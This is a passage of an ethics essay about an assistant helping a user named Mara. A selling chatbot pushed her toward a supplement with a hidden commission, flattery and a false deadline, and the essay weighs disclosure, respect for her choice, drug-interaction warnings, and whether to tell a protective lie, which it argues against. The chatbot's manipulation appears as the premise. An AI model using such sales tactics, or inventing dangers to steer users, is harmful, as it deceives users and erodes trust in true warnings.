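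### What to do if disclosure fails

Suppose the assistant explains the commission, the praise and the false deadline, and Mara still puts the chance at 70% and wants to order. She may have considered what the chatbot did and decided that the supplement is worth trying anyway. If so, the assistant has done what it should. It shouldn't treat every unchanged estimate as proof that the manipulation is still working, as a deprogrammer would.

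But she may be like the students who accepted that their scores were fake and went on believing them. The assistant can check by asking her why she now thinks the supplement is likely to work. If she mentions how well informed she is about her health, she is repeating the chatbot's praise. The assistant can point this out and explain that people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, since this kind of explanation helped when a plain debriefing did not. It can also offer the trials, suggest sleeping on the decision, or recommend asking somebody who isn't selling anything. If she then says she has heard enough, it should place the order, because she is risking the price of a bottle of pills and the money is hers.

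If the supplement reacts dangerously with her heart medicine, the assistant should tell her so before anything else and make clear how serious the danger is. If she seems not to take it in, the assistant can urge her to call her pharmacist. It can also contact a person she has named for emergencies, or hold the order if she has given it that power. The assistant would face the choice at the center of the philosophical dispute, between letting her take the pills and stopping her with a false story, only if all of these steps failed.

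A friend in that position could reasonably tell the story, and even defenders of the second-wrong view can accept that. An assistant has a further reason not to tell it. An assistant that does this for Mara will do it for every user whose situation looks the same to it, and people will find out. Once they know that assistants invent dangers for users' own good, they will have a reason to ignore true warnings, such as one about their heart medicine.
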